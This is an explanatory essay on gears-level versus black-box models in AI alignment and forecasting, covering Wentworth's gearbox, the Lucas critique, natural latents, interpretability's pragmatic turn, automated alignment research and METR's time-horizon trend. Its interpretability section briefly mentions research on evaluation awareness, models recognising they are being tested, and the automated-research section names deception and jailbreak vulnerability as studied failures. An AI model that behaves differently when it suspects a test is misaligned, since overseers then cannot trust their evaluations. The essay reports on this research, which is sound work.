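# Gears-level models and trend extrapolation in AI alignment and AI forecasting

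## What gears-level models, black-box models and trend extrapolation are

A gears-level model explains what a system does by describing its parts and how they interact. A black-box model relates a system's inputs to its outputs without making claims about what happens in between. Trend extrapolation is the most common black-box method in forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI). The forecaster plots past values of some quantity, fits a curve to them and extends it to predict later values. Forecasters of AI progress disagree about how far to trust each kind of model, as do researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of their vocabulary comes from LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, where "gears" came into use in 2017. The underlying disagreement is older, and economists had a famous debate about it in the 1970s.

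### The gearbox

In *Gears vs Behavior* (2019), John Wentworth imagines a box with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. The organisers of a machine-learning contest record hundreds of thousands of crank and wheel rotations, release 70% of them as training data and keep the rest for testing. Hundreds of teams enter, and the best of them combine their algorithms into a program that predicts the wheel's rotation from the crank's very accurately. But the program doesn't show what is inside the box. Wentworth draws two boxes that behave identically from the outside, although one contains three gears and the other five.

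A little arithmetic shows how that can happen. Suppose the gears stand in a single row. Two gears that mesh turn in opposite directions, at speeds inversely proportional to their numbers of teeth, so if gear *k* has N teeth and its neighbour has M, the neighbour turns at −N/M times the speed. Multiply along a row of *n* gears and the teeth of every middle gear cancel:

ωₙ = (−1)ⁿ⁻¹ × (N₁/Nₙ) × ω₁

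Here ω₁ and ωₙ are the speeds of the first and last gears, and N₁ and Nₙ are their numbers of teeth. A row of three gears and a row of five with the same first and last gears produce the same motion. A row of four would turn the wheel backwards, so the contest data could rule it out, but no amount of data on the crank and wheel can distinguish three gears from five.

Wentworth builds on this by defining a gears-level model as one that makes falsifiable predictions about the inside of a system, separate from its predictions about outward behaviour. Such a model could predict every movement of the wheel correctly and still be shown false when somebody takes off the lid. A model that someone could learn completely from outward behaviour is not fully gears-level.

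Wentworth gives several reasons to look inside the box, even for someone who only wants to predict what the wheel will do. First, looking inside is often the quickest way to find out, since a person who can see the gears can predict the wheel at once, with high confidence. Even a partial look helps when data on behaviour are scarce, because any fact about the interior is a further test of the model, which he calls a "side channel". Knowing the gears also helps under distribution shift, a change that puts a system in conditions unlike those in which the data were gathered. If every measurement comes from a hand-turned crank and someone attaches a motor, the contest program has no data from such speeds, while a person who knows the gears has much less to worry about. Finally, the system itself may change. For example, the box may have a switch on top that disconnects the gears. If nobody has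 ever thrown the switch, the data can't show what it does, but anyone who looks inside can work it out.

Wentworth concedes that a black-box model can predict very well when data are abundant, conditions stay the same and nobody alters the system. His ideal case is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that weighs every computable explanation of the data and favours the simpler ones. In the long run it predicts as well as any method could, without examining the system's internal workings. Much of the case for gears-level models therefore depends on how different the future will be from the data.

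### Valentine's tests

Wentworth was sharpening a term that another LessWrong writer, Valentine, had already put into circulation in *Gears in understanding* (2017). That post credits the "gears" language to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught workshops on reasoning, and offers three tests of how "Gears-like" a model is. If one of the model's predictions fails, how much else can you infer? How incoherent is it to imagine that the model is right but one of its variables is different? If you forgot the value of one variable, could you work it out from the others?

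LessWrong's *Gears-Level* page applies the three tests to a row of interlocked gears, which turn alternately clockwise and counterclockwise. Anyone who can see the rest of the row can work out which way a hidden gear turns, and can work it out again after forgetting. It makes no sense to imagine that one gear is reversed while the others turn as before and all of them stay interlocked. If the gears are inside a closed box, a model of the box does badly on all three tests, because as far as an observer can tell, the last gear could turn either way.

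Valentine also imagines someone named Joe, who peeks into the closed box and reports which way the last gear will turn. While the box is closed, Joe's report is evidence, and ten people agreeing with Joe is stronger evidence. Once the lid comes off and the gears plainly imply the opposite, the number of people who agree no longer matters, because either they are wrong or the obvious reading of the gears is wrong. If the last gear does turn the way Joe said, the failure of the obvious reading is informative, because only a limited number of things could explain it. For instance, one of the gears might sit on a vertical track and slide upwards instead of rotating.

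These tests assess the model itself, not its accuracy, and Valentine notes that a model can have plenty of gears and still be wrong. Wentworth's criterion concerns what the model predicts about the inside of the system it describes. He thought Valentine had given good signs for recognising gears-level models but hadn't explained why those signs go together. Wentworth's explanation was that they all follow from the model having internal structure that makes predictions of its own.

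The two accounts can conflict, as they do for the gas law of school chemistry, PV = nRT. Someone who forgets the pressure can recover it from the volume, the temperature and the amount of gas, so the law does well on Valentine's third test. But by Wentworth's definition it has no gears, because a person could learn it entirely from gauges, scales and thermometers, and it makes no prediction about how molecules move.

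### The Lucas critique

Wentworth's main example of a black box failing in real life is the Phillips curve. The economist A. W. Phillips found, in almost a century of data, that inflation tended to be higher when unemployment was lower. *Friedman's Presidential Address in the Evolution of Macroeconomic Thought* (Mankiw and Reis, 2018) recounts how Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow presented this curve in 1960 as a "menu" from which policymakers could choose. Samuelson and Solow added the caveat that people's expectations might shift the curve over time, but most readers remembered the menu rather than the caveat.

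In the late 1960s, Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps, apparently working independently, considered how people's expectations of inflation affect the Phillips curve. On Friedman's account, inflation raises employment only while it takes people by surprise. As they catch on, the effect fades and unemployment returns to what he called its natural rate. "There is no permanent trade-off", he wrote, and he thought the temporary one took about two to five years to wear off. Phelps likewise warned that as people came to anticipate inflation, "the Phillips Curve will gradually shift upward", in a passage quoted in Federal Reserve History's *The Great Inflation*.

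The 1970s proved them right. US inflation reached about 10.5% in 1974 and again in 1980, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Back to the Future?*, and it rose from 1976 to 1979 even though unemployment never fell below 5.7%. The menu of inflation and unemployment rates did not include stagflation, in which both are high.

Robert Lucas turned the episode into a general argument. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), imagines sellers spread over many markets, each of whom sees the price in one market and has to guess how much of a rise is general inflation and how much is extra demand for that particular good. They produce more only to the extent that they suspect extra demand. Averaged over all markets, and slightly simplified, this gives

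output = normal output + θβ × (inflation − expected inflation)

where β measures how strongly sellers respond to a better relative price, and θ is the share of unpredictable price movement that comes from particular markets rather than from the general price level. Set θβ to 0.5, purely for illustration, and let people expect inflation of 2%. In a year when inflation comes in at 4%, output runs about 1% above normal. An economist who plots many such years sees a dependable line: more inflation, more output. Now suppose the government reads the line as a menu and makes 4% the permanent rate. Expected inflation rises to 4%, the bracket goes to zero, and the extra output disappears. If the new policy also makes the general price level more erratic, θ falls, and the slope of the line changes too.

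Lucas called the short-term forecasting success of the economic models of his day unquestioned. He attributed it to forecasters refitting their equations and shifting the intercept when recent errors all fell on one side. This keeps a forecast close to a slowly drifting target, but it gives no ground for confidence about what happens when someone changes policy, because the policy change also moves the target. The resulting errors can be large. When Lucas reworked an earlier estimate of the effect of an investment tax credit, he found that a credit firms expect to come and go could stimulate investment several times more than the estimate implied, since firms have reason to buy while the credit lasts. In his extreme case, the ratio was about seven.

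Wentworth says that a statistical model "with no gears in it" failed when the central bank changed its behaviour. That is a fair description of the bare Phillips curve, but it slightly oversimplifies the large models Lucas was criticising. Those models did have gears, with separate equations for consumption, investment and wages, whose forms theorists had helped to choose. But their builders treated the fitted coefficients as fixed, when the coefficients depended on what people expected the government to do. A model with gears can therefore still fail if the change being studied alters how its parts behave.

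A change of policy does not always break the old relationship at once. The Lucas critique implies that a fitted relationship may shift when the system changes, but not how soon. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker changed course to bring inflation down, which looks like an ideal case for the critique. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Olivier Blanchard found little evidence that the change directly affected the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, but substantial evidence that it affected the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates.

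### Learning about the inside from the outside

Friedman and Phelps could not observe the economy's internal structure directly, so they reasoned from what they already knew about people. Such prior knowledge can help people infer structure from outward behaviour. Wentworth's example is a pair of dice that the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled 20,000 times in the nineteenth century. The dice were slightly but definitely unfair. A table of how often each face came up would be a black-box model. In 1979 the physicist E. T. Jaynes went further by considering how people make dice. The last cut is the hardest to get even, so one axis might be longer or shorter than the other two, and carving the pips removes a little material from the faces with high numbers. Those two guesses accounted for all the bias in the white die. Jaynes concluded that its 3–4 axis must be slightly short, which anyone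 who found the die could check with calipers.

Behaviour can also rule out parts. If you can predict the wheel's motion from the crank's current motion, and knowing its earlier motion doesn't improve the prediction, the box probably contains no sizeable flywheel. Statisticians use the same logic to test causal models when they check which variables add no information once they have accounted for others. This method recovers some of the structure, but rarely all of it.

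### Whether gears come in degrees

Jaynes's model had some structure but gave no figure for how short the axis was. Is a half-specified model like that gears-level or not? Valentine regards the property as a spectrum, running from a jumble of unconnected facts to a clear axiomatic system. Wentworth, in later discussion of his posts, insisted that it is a yes-or-no matter. A pure black-box method works on any system whatever, because it uses no information about the insides. Divide one gearbox into two smaller ones and something changes in kind: you have to check that there is no hidden connection between the halves, but after that you can predict what one half will do when someone hits the other with a hammer, even if nobody has ever tried it. (That initial work is also why he thinks of such models as investments.)

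Several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that an equation found by experiment covers more situations than a list of settings that happen to work, yet the physics behind the equation remains a black box, and every model eventually reaches parts it doesn't explain. Wentworth agreed that the smallest parts are always black boxes, but answered that the classification depends on the model's top-level division. By that rule, averaging three mechanistic models gives a black-box model. He also allowed for applying the label to each part or level of a model instead of to the whole.

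That alternative seems the most useful for AI, because so many forecasts are hybrids. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will automate AI research, starts by extrapolating the trend in AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes with 50% success. The forecast then adjusts the curve for slower growth in computing power and for the help that AI gives to its own developers. The curve is a black box and the feedback from AI to its developers is a gear. Someone who doubts the forecast needs to know which of the two they doubt, and they can't learn that from a single label for the whole model, whether the label is yes-or-no or a matter of degree.

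### Trend extrapolation, reference classes and the outside view

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by extending the curve that its past values follow. In AI the curve is usually exponential. If a quantity has a doubling time of *d* years, then *t* years from now it will be 2^(t/d) times its present size, which makes a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic scale. The AI Futures Project gives a simple example using the revenue of leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year in late 2025 and was growing about 4.1-fold annually, doubling roughly every six months. To reach $100 trillion, most of the world's economic output, revenue would have to double a little over twelve times, which would take about six years, until around the end of 2031. The calculation leaves out who would buy so much AI and how they would fund it. The forecasters give the extrapolation some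 weight, but note that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

Reference class forecasting instead estimates how likely an event is from how often it happened in similar cases. A publisher who wants to know when a textbook will be finished can ignore the author's plans and look up how long comparable textbooks took. "The outside view" originally meant this method. "The inside view" meant forecasting from the particulars of the case, such as the author's schedule or, in AI, a theory of what drives progress.

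People now use the terms much more broadly. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) describes someone who argued that any attempt to understand the takeoff of artificial general intelligence (a rapid climb in ability once AI can do most of what people can) must rely on the outside view, because nobody has ever seen one. Kokotajlo thought this was exactly backwards. Reference classes work best when there are many past cases to count, and there are no past cases of takeoff.

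Kokotajlo drew up two lists, from memory of hundreds of conversations, of what people meant by "outside view" and "inside view". The "outside view" list includes reference classes and trend extrapolation, but also averaging several methods, adjusting for a suspected bias, deferring to large groups, starting from a low prior and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. The "inside view" list includes models of any kind, gears-level ones among them, along with subject expertise, intuitions from imagining the future in detail and deference to a few trusted people. It also includes trend extrapolation when there is an argument for extending that particular trend. Extrapolating without a theory is therefore difficult, since somebody always has to choose the trend. Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines, which estimates how much computing power advanced AI will need, is on both lists.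 Kokotajlo explains that it looks like an inside view compared with extrapolating economic growth, but like an outside view compared with simply trusting the head of an AI company.

Kokotajlo worried that the good reputation of reference classes leads people to trust other methods called "outside view" that have not earned it. His rough guess was that only a fifth of the uses of the term involved a reference class. A person who says "on the outside view, this seems unlikely" may have a dataset, or may just find the idea weird. He proposed dropping both "outside view" and "inside view" and naming the method instead.

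One reviewer of Kokotajlo's essay liked it but kept using the terms "inside view" and "outside view", because they thought the lists reflected a real difference. In their view, people use the outside methods to look for patterns, and the inside methods to look for mechanisms and reason about causes. That is close to Wentworth's distinction and is a useful first way to sort the methods, but it fits some entries badly. Deferring to a few trusted people, for example, is on the inside list but involves no mechanism. Another reviewer thought a permanent ban on the terms was far too strong and suggested asking people what they meant. Kokotajlo called that sensible but stood by the stronger version. Four years later, when he introduced the AI Futures Model, he called it "gearsy" and said some people might call it "inside-viewy", a term he disliked.

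## Mechanistic understanding as an investment, and its use in alignment research

Opening a gearbox takes work, which may not be worthwhile for someone who only wants to know which way the wheel turns. In *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* (November 2019), Wentworth compares this work to a business buying a new machine, which costs a lot at first but makes every later job cheaper. He starts with a maze. Most people solve one by trying a path, continuing while it seems to lead towards the exit and turning back at dead ends. This works on most mazes and requires no knowledge of the layout. A solver could instead look for a long chain of walls with only one opening. Every shortest path from one side of the chain to the other must pass through that opening. Finding the chain could easily take as long as solving the maze, so it isn't worthwhile for a single trip, but it helps with every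 later trip through the same maze.

### Adverts and manioc

Wentworth then imagines the marketing team of an online company that refinances car loans. The team could run A/B tests, showing visitors different adverts and web pages, and keep whatever brings in the most loans. Or it could get anonymised credit records and study the borrowers. It might learn that people with poor credit usually either go bankrupt or greatly improve their scores within two years of taking out a loan.

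He grants that the A/B tests have advantages. They use standard software and need no outside data. A winning advert also makes money immediately, whereas someone still has to turn a fact about borrowers into a better campaign. But the tests can only compare adverts that somebody thought of. They are also subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise for it. Winning adverts also become less effective as audiences change, so the team has to keep testing. Knowing the borrowers can suggest campaigns that nobody had considered and show which expensive experiments are worth running.

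Wentworth says that insights of this kind tend to be permanent, which seems too strong even for his own example. A recession or a new bankruptcy law could change what happens to people with poor credit, much as the policy changes that Lucas studied altered how people responded to inflation. Still, a fact about borrowers will probably outlast a winning banner, which is enough to support the argument. How much this extra durability matters depends on how far ahead you look. Wentworth says that a startup with six months of money left should run the tests, while a thousand-year-old vampire would care only about understanding.

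He also warns against throwing black-box knowledge away. Manioc, a staple crop in parts of South America, contains cyanide. People there developed slow, elaborate ways of removing the poison, probably over hundreds of years, although they didn't know the chemistry. When the Portuguese took the plant to Africa, they left out these apparently pointless steps, and people who ate a lot of manioc over the years fell ill. Many people had to get sick before anyone knew there was a poison to look for. Scientists who know about the cyanide can test a new recipe or breed a safer plant, which the traditional method could not have taught them to do. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* similarly concludes from manioc that a copied technique keeps working while circumstances stay the same, but that adapting it often requires knowing why it worked.

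### The wheel experiment

Wentworth's only experimental evidence is a study at the Catholic University of Lille in which people adjusted the weights on a wheel to make it roll down a ramp faster. He reports that they often found the best settings without getting much better at predicting how other settings would perform. The study's results support his general point, but he gets some of the details wrong.

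The wheel had four spokes, each carrying a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, so there were 12⁴ = 20,736 possible settings. Two things determined its speed. Weights close to the axle make a wheel easier to spin, and an off-centre weight can give it a faster start. Each participant had five tries and then passed the last two settings, with their speeds, to the next person. The experimenters ran 14 chains of five people. After their five tries, participants saw ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether the two would tie.

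The first people in the chains averaged 123.6 metres per hour on their last try, and the fifth people averaged 145.7, out of a possible maximum of about 154. Scores on the prediction test barely changed, from 4.60 out of 10 to 4.47.

The wheels came close to the best settings but, on average, did not reach them. Participants worked alone, one after another, rather than in the cooperating groups Wentworth describes. Since each person took the prediction test only once, the experiment can't show whether individuals learned anything from their own five tries. Participants did understand something, because they scored above the 3.3 or so expected from guessing among three answers.

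Wentworth leaves out the other half of the experiment, which complicates his case. In 14 more chains, each participant also passed on a written theory of what made the wheel fast. These wheels improved at about the same rate as the others. Only six of the 56 people who inherited a theory received one that covered both factors. Those who inherited a theory about how close the weights should be to the axle understood that factor better and the other factor worse, and they mostly built compact, balanced wheels. People who inherited a theory about off-centre weight showed the reverse pattern. A half-right theory can therefore do some harm, because people who hold it are less likely to try the settings that would reveal what is missing.

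Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated the study in Gothenburg with 90 people and found more signs of learning. The grades they gave the written theories rose over the first four generations, as did the speed of the wheels. Some of the improvement may have been copying, since everyone after the first person in each chain had inherited a theory. Scores on the prediction test did not follow either the grades or the speeds. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the test was flawed, because participants had practised building wheels, not comparing them. Wentworth had predicted that people would be more likely to understand how the wheels work if they had to find good settings for many different wheels and ramps, but neither the Lille team nor the Gothenburg team tried that.

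### When understanding pays for itself

A simple calculation shows what the investment argument depends on. Suppose that understanding a system takes G hours and that each problem then takes g hours, while trial and error takes b hours per problem. After n problems, understanding has cost G + gn hours and trial and error has cost bn. Understanding is cheaper once

n > G / (b − g)

With the invented values G = 100, g = 2 and b = 12, the two methods break even at ten problems, when each has taken 120 hours.

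Trial and error can be the better choice when there are few problems to solve or a deadline is close. Solving only six problems takes 112 hours if the team first learns how the system works, compared with 72 hours by trial and error. A team with just 60 hours left would still be studying the system when time ran out, but it could have solved five problems by trial and error.

Change in the system can make understanding it more or less worthwhile. A team that needs a new advert every month because its audience moves on reaches its tenth problem within a year, while a team that needs one every year takes a decade. But if the change alters the gears themselves, the team has to spend the 100 hours again. If that happens more often than every ten problems, the time saved never makes up for the time spent. The investigation may also fail. If it has only an even chance of finding gears that help,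 the expected saving halves and the break-even point moves to 20 problems.

Most people will never face ten problems in most fields. In *When Gears Go Wrong*, a short 2020 talk, mr-hire recommended building gears-level models only in one's main field and around one's most important problems. In other areas, mr-hire suggested that people can get 80% of the benefit for 20% of the effort by learning what kinds of problem a model takes as input and what kinds of solution it outputs. Someone who recognises a problem as game theory can then find a game theorist. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and mr-hire was deliberately overstating the case. One listener doubted that knowing only the inputs and outputs would tell you whether a field could help. Another, Ben Pace, suggested that gears-level models get easier to build with practice, because a few core abstractions carry over between fields.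 Alignment is an alignment researcher's main field, so mr-hire's advice would favour building gears-level models there.

A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that general black-box heuristics are capital too. For example, knowing a few standard games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, helps you predict people in many situations, even though the games describe none of those situations accurately. Wentworth answered that such a model does have gears, namely the players. He agreed that learning how to run A/B tests is an investment, but said the result of a particular test usually isn't, because it soon goes out of date.

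That concession strengthens the case for trial and error more than it might seem to, because a better general method lowers b for every problem at once. If b falls from 12 hours to 4, the break-even point in the illustration rises from ten problems to 50.

### Gliders and the moon

By December 2021 Wentworth was applying the same reasoning to AI. In *The Plan*, he proposed first to clear up basic confusions about agency, such as how to tell whether something is an agent and what it wants, and then to build an AI that correctly learns human values and acts on them. He thought this had a better than even chance of working in time.

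Wentworth wanted to explain why trained neural networks, like living organisms, tend to be modular, with separate parts for separate jobs. A researcher could train many networks of different designs on different tasks, measure the modularity of each and fit a curve. He thought the curve would probably predict modularity very well until engineers built something far outside the range of those networks, which they constantly do. If researchers knew why modularity arises, they could check whether the same reasons apply to a new kind of system, and could design systems to take advantage of them. He expected such an explanation to look roughly like a mathematical proof. It would identify the necessary conditions and show why each one is necessary, so that someone could adapt the argument to other conditions without starting again.

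Wentworth argued that building something, testing it and improving it, as many people prefer to do, works only if you can recognise an improvement. A company can keep testing its website and still lose money if it measures the wrong thing. Researchers can measure stand-ins for alignment, but just as extending the range of gliders would never take anyone to the moon, he didn't expect improving those stand-ins to bring anyone much closer to aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI).

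The glider comparison makes Wentworth's case look stronger than it was. A glider can't reach the moon because it needs air, and there is none on the way. Wentworth had arguments that alignment methods would fail to carry over to AGI, but none as solid as that. He also saw value in engineering. He noted that failed attempts to build amplifiers led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors, and he hoped to build a sort of thermometer that could detect and measure abstractions inside a neural network.

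Wentworth expected even partial progress on the theory to be worth more than anything else he could do until AGI was 18 to 24 months away. He thought he could put together the best available solution in under 12 months, and the rest of that time left room for delays and some testing. His median estimate for AGI was 10 to 15 years away, which he called "more a gut estimate", based on how much the previous decade had surprised him. On an inside view, he wouldn't have been shocked by another AI winter, a period in which progress and funding dry up, but he added that the models predicting one had a poor recent record, so on timing he gave more weight to track record than to mechanism.

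### Natural latents and their critics

*The Plan* relied on alignment research becoming a mature field, with agreed questions and tools, within about five years. Three years later, Wentworth had largely given up on that and put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. He and his collaborator David Lorell had gone further with the theory than he would have expected in 2020, but applying it was harder. They spent three to four months trying to build an editor for changing natural, human-level features of a picture by adjusting the internals of an image-generating network. It didn't work very well, and they learned so little from it that they came to see the project as a major mistake.

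By then Wentworth had two timelines, depending on whether the excitement about the new reasoning models was justified. He leaned towards thinking it was overblown, in which case he expected AI that could broadly improve itself in about ten years and thought another AI winter was likely within a year or so. If the excitement was justified, he expected such AI in two to three years. No AI winter came in 2025 or 2026. On the shorter timeline, the 18-to-24-month point for changing strategy arrived by mid-2026 at the latest.

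Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) keeps the focus on theory "until very late in the game". He accepts that people will have to hand some of the research to AI if time is short, but he expects human understanding to remain the main bottleneck, because somebody has to distinguish real progress from "slop".

The theory is about natural abstraction, his hypothesis that many different minds settle on the same high-level concepts because the world's structure favours them. His standard example is a gas in a box. Each collision between two molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. If each collision made it ten times larger, for example, an error in the twelfth decimal place would ruin the prediction after about a dozen collisions. Soon the only useful information left is what collisions don't change: the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box.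 A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to rely on those same quantities.

Wentworth and Lorell call a summary of this kind a natural latent. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the gas and let Λ be the summary. It has to be redundant, meaning that you can work out Λ, at least roughly, from either part alone. It also has to account for everything the parts have in common, so that once you know Λ, looking at one part tells you nothing more about the other:

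P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

If both conditions hold, Λ contains all the information that carries over from one part to the other. Wentworth hopes to eventually find concepts like this inside an AI, choose one that would make a good goal, and redirect the AI's problem-solving towards it. A lot is still missing. For instance, natural latents may show which quantities belong in a high-level law, but they don't give the law itself, and he says the question of how networks represent such concepts is wide open.

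One commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* thought that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds work, so an AI might not form them naturally, and complained that Wentworth had jumped from a few examples to a general theory. A second compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy, and doubted that anyone could redirect a mind with a small edit, since values are probably spread messily throughout it. A third replied that people can easily make plans for goals they don't hold, which suggests that the ability to plan is at least partly separable from the goals. The second commenter agreed that this might work for a few minutes but not for long, because people eventually ask themselves why they are doing something.

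### Interpretability turns pragmatic

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs, has tested the investment argument on a larger scale. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once hoped that the field would fully reverse-engineer AI models, but he had moved away from that hope by July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him. Later that year, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on AGI going well, and that it would measure its progress on proxy tasks. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and developing new ones only when those fail.

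*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws on Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In that work, a simple form of steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity to change its behaviour, was more effective than more complex methods. Steering doesn't fit neatly into Wentworth's distinction between gears-level and black-box models, because it acts on an AI's internals but needs no account of how the parts work together.

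The team's change of course is evidence that full understanding takes more work, or takes longer to become useful, than some of the people best placed to pursue it had hoped. It doesn't show that such understanding would be of little use. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises the new approach for judging success by a chosen downstream metric, which is close to Wentworth's complaint about stand-ins for alignment. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for how they will be useful, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have supplied one. That may be true, but the same argument would justify almost any research, including research that never becomes useful.

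### Automated researchers and the recognition of progress

The best recent result for trial and error comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave AI agents ten problems, among them deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Five agents at a time worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them on small open models and built on whatever scored best. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

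(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that went from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks, so a method that brought no improvement on even one benchmark scored zero overall.

On all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 methods. The comparison is therefore better evidence that having many tries is valuable than that those researchers understood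 less. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, which is a very large drop in b.

All this depended on good existing measures of the ten failures, which is partly why Chen and colleagues chose those problems. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not generalise. That fits Wentworth's warning about measuring the wrong thing, but using several different benchmarks largely solved the problem without any new theory of agency. Where nobody can tell whether a problem is solved, trial and error cannot finish, and the break-even calculation no longer applies.

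AI models have done much worse at recognising promising research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. The researchers scored proposals, discussed disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. From the confident judgements, Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores. They estimated that human researchers would pick the higher-scoring proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing because the margin of error was about ten points. It scored 69% on pairs that answered different research questions. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models at the time on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues think future models could close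 the gap with humans.

Models are also weak at proposing research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with human papers published in 2026. The AI agents were better at finding the directions a field would take than at turning them into concrete approaches. In a blind expert review, the proposals trailed the human papers most on likelihood of success, and the ideas that no human paper shared did worst.

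These results fit Wentworth's claim that recognising progress is the bottleneck, at least for AI. They give less support to his remedy, since the researchers in *TASTE* improved their agreement through discussion, not by developing a deeper theory. Both benchmarks use human choices as the standard, so a model could in principle lose marks for being right when the humans were wrong. Before their discussions, the *TASTE* researchers agreed only 53% of the time, as you might expect in a field where people don't yet know what to look for, although some disagreements arose because somebody had misread a proposal.

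## Forecasting AI by extending trend lines

The best-known trend line in AI forecasting shows how the time horizons of the leading models have grown since 2019. It comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests how much AI models can do without human help. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) aims for a measure that will outlast ordinary benchmarks, which stop distinguishing between models once scores approach 100%. A scale in minutes and hours can cover both GPT-3, which failed every task longer than a minute, and a model that can do an afternoon's programming.

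### Measuring a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of about 30, takes eight hours. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers used the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as each task's length. They estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable timings.

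Each model then tried each task about eight times. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, so Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log L)))

Here L is the length of the task and β measures how sharply success falls as length increases. When L equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, had a time horizon of 59 minutes. The same curve also gives the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was only about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

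The last step was to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The slope gave a doubling time of 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. To extend the line, a forecaster uses

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then and D is the doubling time. Suppose that the horizon was one hour in March 2025. Twenty months later, in November 2026, a seven-month doubling time gives 2^(20/7), or about 7 hours. A four-month doubling time gives 2⁵, or 32 hours.

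*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Growth from one hour to 27 in twenty months means a doubling about every 4.2 months, which is much closer to the faster line than to the slower one, though the comparison is rough because the tasks were new and harder.

Both lines were available in March 2025. Kwa and colleagues had noticed that models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of about three months. They thought this was too few models to support a forecast, so they created very short tasks to measure older models and extend the line back to 2019. This was a sensible way to handle noisy data, but it gave the slower years more influence over the slope. The choice makes a big difference to longer forecasts. A horizon of 167 hours, about a month of work, is 7.4 doublings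 from a horizon of one hour. The slower line reaches it in mid-2029 and the faster one in late summer 2027.

### The case for straight lines

Joel Becker, who also works at METR, describes in *Straight lines on graphs* how people come to trust this method. He says that hardly anyone starts out believing you can extend a line across several orders of magnitude, and that argument rarely persuades them. They come to believe it after making their own predictions and noticing that extending the trend line was more accurate. Becker admits that his essay illustrates this intuition more than it provides evidence for it.

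He suggests starting by assuming that AI's abilities improve at similar rates in different fields, even when their current levels are far apart. For example, METR found that time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, a gap of roughly five to seven doublings. If both time horizons keep doubling every seven months, computer use is three to four years behind.

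Becker nevertheless doubted that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, had sped up AI progress in general in 2024. He gave three other possible reasons for the bend in METR's line. Developers may increasingly train models on the kinds of task that METR uses, since both training and METR's tests need answers that a computer can check easily. The harder tasks may favour AI, for instance by letting it run a scoring program an unlimited number of times. The bend may also have been luck, since the line then had only about 20 useful points, though he added that this would become less plausible as more points came in.

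In early 2026, METR's enlarged set of tasks gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, according to *METR Time Horizons*, and in November Kinniment and colleagues put it at 3.6 months. Luck can't easily explain these additional data points, but Becker's worry about training still matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later data. Progress had sped up on three measures, which rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It had not sped up on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools.

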